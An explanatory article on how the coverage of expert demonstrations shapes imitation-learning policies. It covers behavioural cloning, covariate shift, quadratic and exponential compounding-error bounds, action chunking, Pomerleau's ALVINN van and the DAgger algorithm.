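# How the make-up of expert demonstrations shapes what imitation learners do

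## Imitation learning and the states its data cover

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert is usually a person, but can also be a scripted controller or an already trained program. Engineers use the method because people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. This holds for web sites and computer games as well as for robots. The program's eventual behaviour depends on which situations the recordings contain.

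Suppose a robot arm with a camera, a few joints and a gripper has to pick up a red block from a table and put it on a green one. The *state* is the condition of the whole scene at one moment, including the joint angles, where the blocks lie and whether the gripper holds anything. An *action* is the command the arm receives at that moment, such as the joint angles it should reach within the next thirtieth of a second. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. The probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers.

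To teach the arm, a person steers it through the task by remote control while a computer records each state and the command the person gave. This recording is a *demonstration*, a sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$. A *rollout* has the same form, but the policy chooses the actions. With each action, the arm moves and the scene changes, and then the policy chooses again. These definitions follow Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Santana adds that a real robot rarely has access to the full state, so the policy has to work from an *observation*, such as a camera image and some joint readings.

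A policy's *state distribution* gives the probability of finding it in each state at a randomly chosen step of a run. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write it as $\rho_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_\pi^t$, where $\rho_\pi^t$ gives the probability of each state at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps. In a block-stacking task, a clumsy policy has a different state distribution from a skilled one because it spends part of its time among toppled blocks.

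### Two ways of learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method. It cuts the demonstrations into separate pairs of state and action and treats them as an ordinary prediction exercise: given this state, what did the expert do? Santana writes the aim as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_E}\left[\ell(a, f(s,\theta))\right],$$

where $p_E$ is the distribution of pairs that the expert produces, $f(s,\theta)$ is the policy's output, and the loss $\ell$ grows as that output departs from the expert's action $a$. Nobody knows $p_E$ itself, so training minimises the average over the $M$ recorded pairs instead:

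$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)).$$

For continuous commands such as joint angles, $\ell$ is commonly the squared distance $\lVert a - f(s,\theta)\rVert^2$. For a choice from a fixed list, it is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s,\theta)$, which is about 0.1 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. Gradient descent then changes $\theta$ in small steps that lower the average loss. The average covers only recorded states, each weighted by how often it occurs in the recordings. Because training shuffles the state-action pairs, the loss does not connect an action with the state it leads to.

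*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced adversarial imitation learning, which lets the learner practise. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the method as a loop that runs the current policy and stores what happens, updates a classifier that separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's, then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward comes from the classifier. If $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair is the expert's, a common choice is $r(s,a) = -\ln(1 - D(s,a))$, so a pair with $D = 0.3$ earns 0.36 and one with $D = 0.9$ earns 2.3. The expert need not supply anything after the initial demonstrations, but the learner needs a great deal of practice, which is slow in simulation and, as Santana notes, possibly dangerous on a physical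 machine.

### Covariate shift and coverage

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner visits when it acts. The right action in each state stays the same, but the mix of states changes. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the states the learner will visit. Spencer and colleagues express coverage through the ratio $\rho_\pi(s)/\rho_E(s)$, where $\rho_\pi$ is the learner's state distribution and $\rho_E$ is the expert's. If the learner spends 5% of its time in a state and the expert spends only 0.1%, the ratio is 50. The ratio is infinite for states that the learner visits and the expert never does.

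On a real table no state recurs exactly, so coverage depends on how close the nearest recorded state is. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured this distance for a task much like the block example, in which a low-cost arm picks out a green ball from among red ones and drops it in a basket. The ball in a new demonstration lay a median of 19 mm from the nearest ball position in the training data with 12 training demonstrations, and 5 mm with 200. One of the tested policies, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. However, more demonstrations improve other things besides coverage. When Cowling held their number fixed, rollouts with placements far from the training data failed only slightly more often, and that difference could be chance.

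### Three reasons why the data may not supply the action

The learner's own errors can take it into states that the demonstrations don't cover. If the gripper closes a few millimetres too far to the left, the block tilts between the fingers, and the camera shows a tilted block that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next action is then little better than a guess, and over a long task such errors can compound. Santana lists several sources for the initial error, including a network too small to reproduce the expert, noisy sensors and delayed motor commands. A policy that copies the expert more accurately makes fewer errors, and researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on common simulated benchmarks, including Ho and Ermon's, provided the network was flexible enough to represent the expert's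 policy. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, because engineers who build self-driving cars do encounter compounding errors.

A different problem arises when the demonstrations omit a state that even a faultless run must pass through. Suppose the operator records picking up and putting down as separate exercises and returns the arm to a standard pose after each. No recording then shows the arm setting off towards the green block with the red one it has just lifted, though every successful rollout includes that stretch. Imitating the recorded states perfectly doesn't teach the policy what to do there, and a better policy reaches the stretch more often, because a poor one drops the block before getting that far. Spencer and colleagues assume in their analysis that the recorded states are those the expert visits while doing the task from start to finish, which isn't true when the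 parts are recorded separately. Practice alone may not solve the problem either. In adversarial imitation learning, the classifier has no expert examples from the missing stretch, so it may well give correct behaviour there a low score.

Demonstrations can also lack a condition that is present throughout every test run. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at roughly 500 lux and tested the policies in ordinary room light, at 117 to 394 lux. One of them, a version of Diffusion Policy (which produces a short sequence of actions by removing noise from random numbers in steps), often never moved the arm. It started in 2 of 50 rollouts in the dim room, and the same trained networks started in 16 of 50 in brighter light. The difference in lighting therefore explains part of the failure, but the policy still failed to start in 34 rollouts even in the brighter light.

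Even when the demonstrations include a state, the observation may not be enough to determine the correct action. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a cup, inspects it and puts it back. The camera images before and after the inspection can be almost identical, but the robot should reach for the cup only in the first case. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a button that the robot must press a given number of times. After each press the arm hovers over the same button, and whether it should press again or stop depends only on the count. In the paper's notation, the expert's action depends on the observation $o_t$ and on a task state $z_t$, here the count, which can be determined from the history but not from $o_t$ alone.

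A policy that receives only $o_t$ must use the same rule for both cases. Under squared loss, the best output is the average of the recorded actions. If half of the demonstrations move the arm 4 cm down from this point and half move it 4 cm up, the average action is not to move. A policy that samples from the recorded actions does move the arm, but in the wrong direction half the time. More demonstrations of the same kind would contain the same mixture of actions. Even a pause can cause this problem. In *VREgo* (2026), people held still for about a second before letting go of an object, and the robot, which could not tell how long it had paused, seldom let go.

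The natural remedy is to give the policy some memory. Zhao and colleagues left a trained policy's weights unchanged and added a program that tracks the stage of the task and steers the actions accordingly. On a real arm, success on three tasks that require memory rose from 25.7% to 57.1%. The program also locates objects and guides the arm towards them, so memory may not explain all of the improvement. Spencer and colleagues report that when past actions are fed directly into a policy, practitioners often see it score well on recorded data and then do badly when it acts, because the previous action predicts the next one so well that a single mistake can perpetuate itself.

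### What held-out error measures

The usual check on a trained network is to set some demonstrations aside and compute the loss on them. In most of machine learning this works, because the test cases come from the same source as the training data and a prediction does not affect the next input. An arm's action does affect it. The held-out loss estimates the average error over the expert's states, while the quality of a rollout depends on the error over the learner's own. If the ratio $\rho_\pi(s)/\rho_E(s)$ never exceeds some number $C$, then

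$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\left[\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)}\,\ell\right] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}[\ell].$$

If $C = 1$, a held-out error of 1% means the learner's error is at most 1% when it acts. If $C = 50$, that error could be as high as 50%, and if the ratio is infinite, the held-out error places no bound on it.

The held-out demonstrations don't include the tilted block because the expert did not tilt it. They also lack the stretch between picking up and putting down, because they were recorded by the same procedure as the training set. They do include ambiguous observations, but these add very little to the measured error. If an operator waits two seconds before moving and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the recording has 60 nearly identical frames in which the right action is to stay put and one in which it is to move. A policy that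 always stays put is wrong on one frame in 61, and the next frame comes from the recording, where the operator moved anyway. On the robot, the next frame shows the same motionless arm, so the policy stays put again and the arm never moves.

Cowling's tests produced a very similar result. Diffusion Policy, trained on demonstrations that included the operator's initial wait, had the lowest held-out error of all the models but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The arm never left its rest pose in 96% of the rollouts. When Cowling removed the initial wait from the training data, success in a matched comparison rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Nothing in the held-out scores predicted this improvement.

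The comparison between models is not entirely fair, since Cowling scored some policies on predictions further into the future than others, and errors grow with that distance. SmolVLA and π0.5, two large pretrained networks that take images and a written instruction and return actions, can be compared directly. After 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm started moving, success was 71% and 73%. Almost all of the difference therefore came from rollouts in which the arm never started, a failure that no demonstration can contain because the person always moved. These results come from one task on one arm, but *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) had already reported the same kind of mismatch, with success rates that kept rising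 while held-out loss rose substantially.

Held-out error gives some indication of how well a policy will perform. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with simulated success across 27 trained policies and found a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be perfect agreement between low error and high success. The correlation is imperfect partly because long, harmless movements through the air dominate the average, while the brief moment of grasping hardly counts. When Huang and colleagues scored only the critical moments and matched the calculation more closely to how the robot executes its actions, the correlation improved to −0.87. This measure is more useful, but the critical moments still come from demonstrations. To catch an arm that never starts, Cowling proposes showing the policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted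 actions would move the arm within a second, but someone has to have that failure in mind to design the test.

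## Compounding error: when a small mistake grows with the length of the task

Suppose a policy trained by behavioural cloning picks the wrong action in 1% of the states the expert visits. How far it falls short of the expert over a whole task depends on the number of steps and on what the policy does after its first mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this shortfall that grows with the square of the number of steps. Later work found conditions under which the shortfall grows more slowly, and others under which it grows much faster.

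### The quadratic bound

Let a task last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the block task, the cost might be 0 while the arm is on course and 1 while it isn't. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The learner's error rate on the expert's states at step $t$ is $\epsilon_t$, and $\epsilon$ is the average of these rates over all $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* as

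$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

To derive it, consider only the learner's first mistake. Until then the learner has chosen the same actions as the expert, so it is in a state the expert would also have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After the mistake the learner may be anywhere, and the demonstrations give no information about how it behaves there. The worst case is a cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, where the expert might have paid nothing. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

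$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle expression is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. Reaching the full $T^2\epsilon$ requires the mistakes to come early. Ross and Bagnell give an example with $J(\pi) = (1-\epsilon T)J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$, which fits a policy that goes wrong at the first step with probability $\epsilon T$ and then incurs cost for the whole run. It copies the expert perfectly at all other steps, so its average error rate is only $\epsilon$.

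### A task of 100 steps

Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, and suppose the expert's cost is zero. A learner that never recovers is still on course after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$, so its expected cost at step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$. Over the run this comes to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1-0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37.$$

If a learner recovers at once, only the wrong actions themselves count as errors, and there are $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ of these on average. Both learners have the same error rate on the expert's states, so a test on held-out demonstrations would not show the difference between them. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

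| Steps $T$ | Never recovers | Recovers at once | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 114 | 2 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

When the task length doubles from 10 to 20 steps, the total loss of a learner that never recovers from a mistake almost quadruples, as a quadratic law predicts. The loss grows more slowly on long tasks because it cannot exceed $T$ over $T$ steps. For the same reason, the bound is informative only while $T\epsilon$ is below 1.

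Most real mistakes lie between these extremes. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They show that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon,$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. The proof lets the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which adds at most $u$ if it is wrong, and after $T$ such moves the learner is acting alone. If the expert needs five steps to straighten a tilted block, $u$ is about 5 and so is the expected cost in the example. If the arm knocks the block off the table and nobody can retrieve it, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The demonstrations don't measure the error rate that this result needs, which is why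 Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm asks the expert to label states from the learner's own runs.

### The density ratio and three regimes

The ratio $\rho_\pi(s)/\rho_E(s)$ from the previous section connects the two error rates. If it never exceeds $C$, a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states has at most $C\epsilon$ on its own. Spencer and colleagues combine this with the results above:

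$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + \min\left(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon\right).$$

With $C = 50$, $u = 1$ and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost of a 1,000-step task is at most 500. That is still a poor result, but doubling the length of the task only doubles this limit.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data drives both $\epsilon$ and the bound to zero. In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the expert's policy, so some error is unavoidable, and it leads the learner to states that the expert never visits and for which there are no examples. Only further access to the expert can prevent quadratic growth in general. In the Goldilocks regime, between these two, the network is again too limited, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so $C$ is finite. They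 speculate that many real problems belong in this middle regime.

For this middle regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of methods that use the existing demonstrations and a simulator but no further help from the expert. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the density ratio at each recorded state, and multiplies the loss at that state by the ratio. It then trains a new policy and repeats these steps, because the new policy visits a different mix of states. If slightly crooked grasps have a ratio of 50, their loss counts 50 times as much, and training trades some accuracy elsewhere for accuracy on those grasps.

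The extra cost of this version is at most $Tu(\epsilon+\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the reweighted loss and $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratio. The factor $C$ disappears because the reweighted loss already estimates the error on the learner's own states. Another version compares the states that the learner's actions lead to with the expert's next states. It doesn't require a finite ratio, but the learner must be able to get back to the expert's states in a single step.

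Spencer and colleagues did not test ALICE, because plain behavioural cloning left little room for improvement on their benchmarks. They also describe a small problem in which a mistake takes $k$ steps to undo, and both cloning and ALICE can incur costs of order $T^2\epsilon$. Having an expert label the learner's states keeps the cost to order $kT\epsilon$. A finite ratio may not be the only condition that makes it possible to avoid quadratic growth. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines another, reward-agnostic policy completeness, under which efficient algorithms avoid it even though the learner cannot represent the expert.

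### A state with no examples

More demonstrations of the same kind do not reduce an infinite density ratio. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the expected number of examples of a state $s$ is $nT\rho_E(s)$. If the expert spends 0.1% of its time in $s$, 100 demonstrations of 100 steps contain about 10 examples, and 1,000 demonstrations contain about 100. If the expert spends no time there, neither set contains any. ALICE's reweighting doesn't help either, because it can only enlarge terms that are already in the loss.

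Two policies that agree on every recorded state and differ everywhere else have the same training loss. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does not change this. The network and how it generalises from nearby states determine which policy training produces.

Even the quadratic bound does not apply when sub-tasks are recorded separately, because its derivation uses the error rate on the states of an expert who does the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and 10 of them, between picking up and putting down, appear in no recording. The policy is perfect on the other 90 but has a 20% chance of an irrecoverable mistake at each of the 10. Its error rate on the recorded states is zero, so the formula would predict that it does no worse than the expert. In fact it completes only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of its runs. Its error rate over the whole task is 2%, but this can't be measured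 from the recordings.

### Log loss and the length of the task

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given and does not show how quickly that rate falls as demonstrations accumulate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) answer this question for the easy regime and find that long tasks need far fewer demonstrations than earlier theory suggested.

Their analysis uses the probability $q$ that the learner would disagree with the expert at least once along an expert run. A disagreement can at worst spoil the whole run, so the extra cost is at most $Tq$. The older argument then bounds $q$ by $T\epsilon$, which gives the quadratic bound $T^2\epsilon$, but $T\epsilon$ can be much larger than $q$. Suppose each run has 100 steps. A policy that errs once in every run has $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $q = 100\%$. A policy that errs at every step of one run in 100 has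 the same $\epsilon$, but its $q$ is 1%. The extra cost could be 100 for the first policy and is at most 1 for the second, while the quadratic bound is 100 for both.

Training with the loss $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, the *log loss*, controls $q$ directly. Adding this loss over a run gives the negative logarithm of a product, the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's entire sequence of actions in the recorded states. Minimising it therefore amounts to choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. Standard statistical results on such estimates then limit $q$ in terms of the number of runs, whatever their length. If the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

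$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \le 8T\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier analyses had $T^2$ in place of $T$. To keep the extra cost below a fixed amount, a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations, where the older bound asked for four times as many. If only success or failure at the end counts, so that a whole run costs at most 1, the factor $T$ disappears altogether.

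This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result. A learner with a fixed error rate can still fall short of the expert by an amount that grows with $T^2$, but under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, more demonstrations reduce the errors fast enough to offset one factor of $T$. One assumption is that the same network chooses the actions at every step. If each step has a separately trained policy, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic dependence returns. It also returns in the worst case when the expert acts partly at random. If the network can only match the expert up to some average error per step, the older bound is tight in general. Foster and colleagues leave detailed study of that case to later work.

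They also prove that, under the same assumptions, no method can do better than order $T/n$ on every problem, even if it can query the expert during training. Queries can still help on particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but the correction afterwards is simple, so a learner that can ask for the correction can do well without mastering the first action.

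In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a learner controlling a simulated walker lost about the same share of the expert's reward in runs of 50 and 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, that share fell slightly as runs became longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more data. When the task was to complete a string of brackets, the learner lost more on longer strings, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the expert's policy. These results support the theory under favourable conditions, because the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, so the learner could certainly represent the expert's policy. This can't be guaranteed when the expert is a person using a remote control. Squared error did about as well as log loss on the walker and in a simple driving task, so the experiments don't establish that the choice of loss function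 made the difference.

### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements works for moves in a game or words in a text, but not for joint angles. If the expert commands 30.00 degrees and the learner commands 30.01, that counts as a disagreement. A learner with continuous outputs will practically always disagree with the expert somewhere, so $q$ equals 1 and Foster and colleagues' bound becomes useless. A robot's error is better measured by how far its path departs from the expert's, and that distance can grow exponentially.

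As a made-up example, let $x_t$ be the arm's distance in millimetres from its intended path, which changes according to $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is now a correcting command. Without any correction the distance halves at every step, so the expert leaves $u_t$ at zero. Suppose the learner instead learns the rule $u_t = 0.6x_t$. If the arm is never more than 0.1 mm off course in the recordings, the learner's command is never wrong by more than 0.06 mm there, and its training loss is tiny. When the learner controls the arm, however, the arm's distance from the path is multiplied by 1.1 at each step, so 0.1 mm becomes almost 1.4 metres over 100 steps.

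*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that such growth can be unavoidable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two theorems, which both assume that the expert's policy is smooth and copes with small disturbances. The first theorem concerns systems that settle down by themselves, as in the example. It shows that an algorithm will suffer exponential growth on at least one such system if it produces a smooth policy that looks only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The second concerns systems that may need constant correction, like a stick balanced on a hand. It shows that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on every such system if it has only ordinary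 demonstrations. Both theorems describe worst cases, and a particular robot may not be one of them. In the one-dimensional example, a few precise recordings would reveal the faulty rule.

Zhang and colleagues show that two common practices in robotics avoid the problem by breaking one of the theorems' conditions each. The first is to predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, and have the robot execute some or all of it before it observes its surroundings again. Between predictions, the learner cannot make its own deviation worse by reacting to it. In the example, suppose a chunk of 10 actions has the same error on every recorded frame as before. The distance in the recordings halves at each step, so the errors within the chunk do too. After 10 steps the distance has shrunk to about 1.3% of its initial value, whereas the learner that reacts at every step has multiplied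 it by 2.6.

Chunking only works if the system settles down without feedback from the policy. If the example becomes $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$, the distance grows unless the actions correct it. Suppose the expert uses $u_t = -0.7x_t$ and the learner uses $u_t = -0.1x_t$. The learner that reacts at every step again multiplies the distance by 2.6 over 10 steps, but with chunks of 10 the factor is about 5.3. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robot arms do settle without feedback from the policy, because the policy only sends target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm to them.

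For systems that do need constant correction, they change the data. While the expert demonstrates, the equipment adds random noise to some of the commands, and the recording shows how the expert responds to the resulting deviations. If the noise pushes the arm 10 mm off course instead of 0.1 mm, the faulty rule is wrong by 6 mm instead of 0.06 mm. Its squared error is then 10,000 times as large, so training is very likely to correct it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, strong enough noise improved cloning about as much as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than those methods.

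Spencer and colleagues argue that the learner needs repeated access to the expert in the hard regime, while Zhang and colleagues find that one round of noisy demonstrations can be enough. The conclusions differ because Zhang and colleagues assume that the expert recovers from small disturbances and that the learner can, with enough data, imitate the expert closely on the recorded states. In the hard regime, the learner's network cannot imitate the expert that closely, however much data it has.

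### Actions chosen from a list

Many recent robot models divide each continuous command into bins and choose a bin much as a language model chooses the next token. The learner can then match the expert's choice exactly again, and it can be trained with log loss over a finite list of bins. But the robot executes one representative value from the chosen bin, so its command is slightly off even when the bin is correct. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) examines whether this rounding error compounds.

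Dividing a 100 mm range into 250 bins and rounding each command to the middle of its bin changes the command by at most 0.2 mm. If the effect of a past error halves at every step, the total deviation at any moment is at most $0.2(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.4$ mm, no matter how long the task lasts. But this deviation can still push the arm into a state where the policy chooses a different bin. Cao and Xie therefore need to assume both that the system damps small errors and that the policy's probability of choosing each bin changes only slightly between neighbouring states. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations matters in the same way as in Foster and colleagues' analysis, and the error due to rounding grows at most polynomially with $T$.

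The second assumption explains why this result doesn't contradict the exponential lower bounds. Ordinary smoothness requires only that neighbouring states lead to similar commands, and Cao and Xie show that exponential growth remains possible under that weaker condition. Their condition is demanding, because a policy that always picks the same bin in the same state must switch abruptly between bins somewhere. A relaxed version ignores switches between bins whose commands are almost equal. Evenly spaced bins suit this version well, but bins that a network has learned from the data may not, because they can give neighbouring states quite different commands even if their average rounding error on the demonstrations is small.

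Finer bins and chunks do not supply the missing recordings between separately recorded sub-tasks, and noise adds examples only near what the expert was already doing. If an operator records the picking-up exercise with a centimetre of noise, the data will show the arm a centimetre away from its usual path to the red block. But the green block may be 30 centimetres away, and the recording still ends before the arm starts moving towards it.

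## Learning to drive: recording the expert's corrections

A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording of careful driving has almost no examples of steering back from the edge. A learner that drifts to the edge then has almost nothing to copy. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described this problem in the late 1980s while building ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images.

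### Shifted images of the road

The first version of ALVINN avoided the problem because it learned from computer-generated pictures instead of a driver. Pomerleau (*ALVINN*, 1989) trained it on 1,200 of these pictures, which showed roads from many positions and angles. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead, so for a view from near the verge, the correct answer was to steer back. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

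Generating the pictures took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on generated pictures of gently curving roads did badly at a sharp bend. Pomerleau therefore switched to real driving in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove the van while the network learned to predict the current steering direction from the current camera image. The images were realistic, but the data no longer included examples of recovery, because the person kept to the middle of the road.

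Pomerleau made the missing examples from the recorded ones. Software shifted each image left and right in steps of 0.25 metres, creating 14 extra views from positions up to 1.75 metres to either side. To keep the perspective right, it moved the nearby road at the bottom of the image further than the distant road at the top. It also adjusted the driver's steering direction for each shift.

The rule from the first ALVINN gives an idea of how large such a change can be. Suppose the van points straight along a straight road but is $y$ metres to one side of the middle. The arc that meets the middle $L$ metres ahead has radius

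$$R = \frac{L^2 + y^2}{2y}.$$

With $L = 7$, the radius is 25 metres if the van is 1 metre off and about 15 metres if it is 1.75 metres off. The driver's own command at that moment was to go straight.

Real driving also included long straight stretches, where the network received many similar images and began to steer straight everywhere, forgetting what it had learned about bends. Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 of them at a time with the newest image and its 14 shifted copies. He discarded the ten scenes with the lowest error, which the network had already learned. He chose the other five at random, because a scene in which the driver made a mistake has a high error and would otherwise stay in the pool indefinitely.

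After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) reports that a later version reached 55 miles per hour. The 1991 paper does not compare the network with one trained without the shifted images, so it is hard to say how much those images contributed to this success.

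The shifts require no extra work from the driver, which also matters in the later case of a robot with chopsticks. But they only cover errors that the engineer thought of and can correct by calculation. They change the van's position across the road but not its heading, so they include no view from a van already pointing at the ditch.

### DAgger

A more general approach is to let the learner make its own errors and ask the expert what to do about them. This is the idea of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm by Ross and colleagues. It runs as follows:

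1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, act with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, which at each step takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's otherwise.
3. Run this mixture for one or more runs of $T$ steps and store the states it visits.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, which gives $D_i = \{(s, \pi_E(s))\}$.
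5. Add $D_i$ to $D$.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $D$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ rounds, keep whichever policy did best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, $\beta_i$ is zero after that and the learner acts alone. If it drifts towards the right-hand edge of the road, the expert labels each image with a left turn of the wheel, but the vehicle keeps moving right. The next policy learns from these labels and all the earlier data, which show how to drive in the middle.

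To see what this procedure guarantees, suppose the learner acts alone and write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the average loss of a policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$. The loss of $\hat\pi_i$ on its own states is then $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$. Always choosing the policy that fits all the data so far is a known strategy in online learning, the theory of making repeated predictions while the data keep changing. For suitable loss functions it satisfies

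$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N, \qquad \epsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy on all the states collected, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The best of the $N$ policies cannot be worse than their average, so at least one of them has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on the states it visits itself. That is the quantity which held-out demonstrations could not measure. With the earlier result on mistakes that cost at most $u$ each when the expert takes over afterwards, it gives

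$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. For $T = 100$, $u = 5$ and $\epsilon_N = 1\%$, the extra cost is 5 plus this constant, where the quadratic bound for behavioural cloning allows 100.

The proof of this guarantee needs on the order of $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithms, if each round contains unlimited runs, and on the order of $u^2T^2$ if each contains only a few. It also assumes a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which simple linear controllers can satisfy but deep networks generally do not. $\epsilon_N$ may also be larger than the error on the expert's states alone, because a single policy must now fit a wider mixture of states. If the best policy errs in 4% of the collected states, the extra cost in the example rises to 20.

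The guarantee is useful only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If a vehicle has gone over a cliff, no action the expert recommends can bring it back, and the bound is quadratic again, as it was for the block knocked off the table. Labels from the moments before the fall may still teach the learner to stay on the road, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### A racing kart and a plumber

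Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off at any point. After a fall, the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track. A person labelled each image with the correct joystick position. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image into a steering value five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

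Behavioural cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps. The laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, also collects labels on the learner's states, but it produces a random mixture of policies, some of them poor. After 20 rounds, its policy still fell off the track about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15, far fewer rounds than the theory requires.

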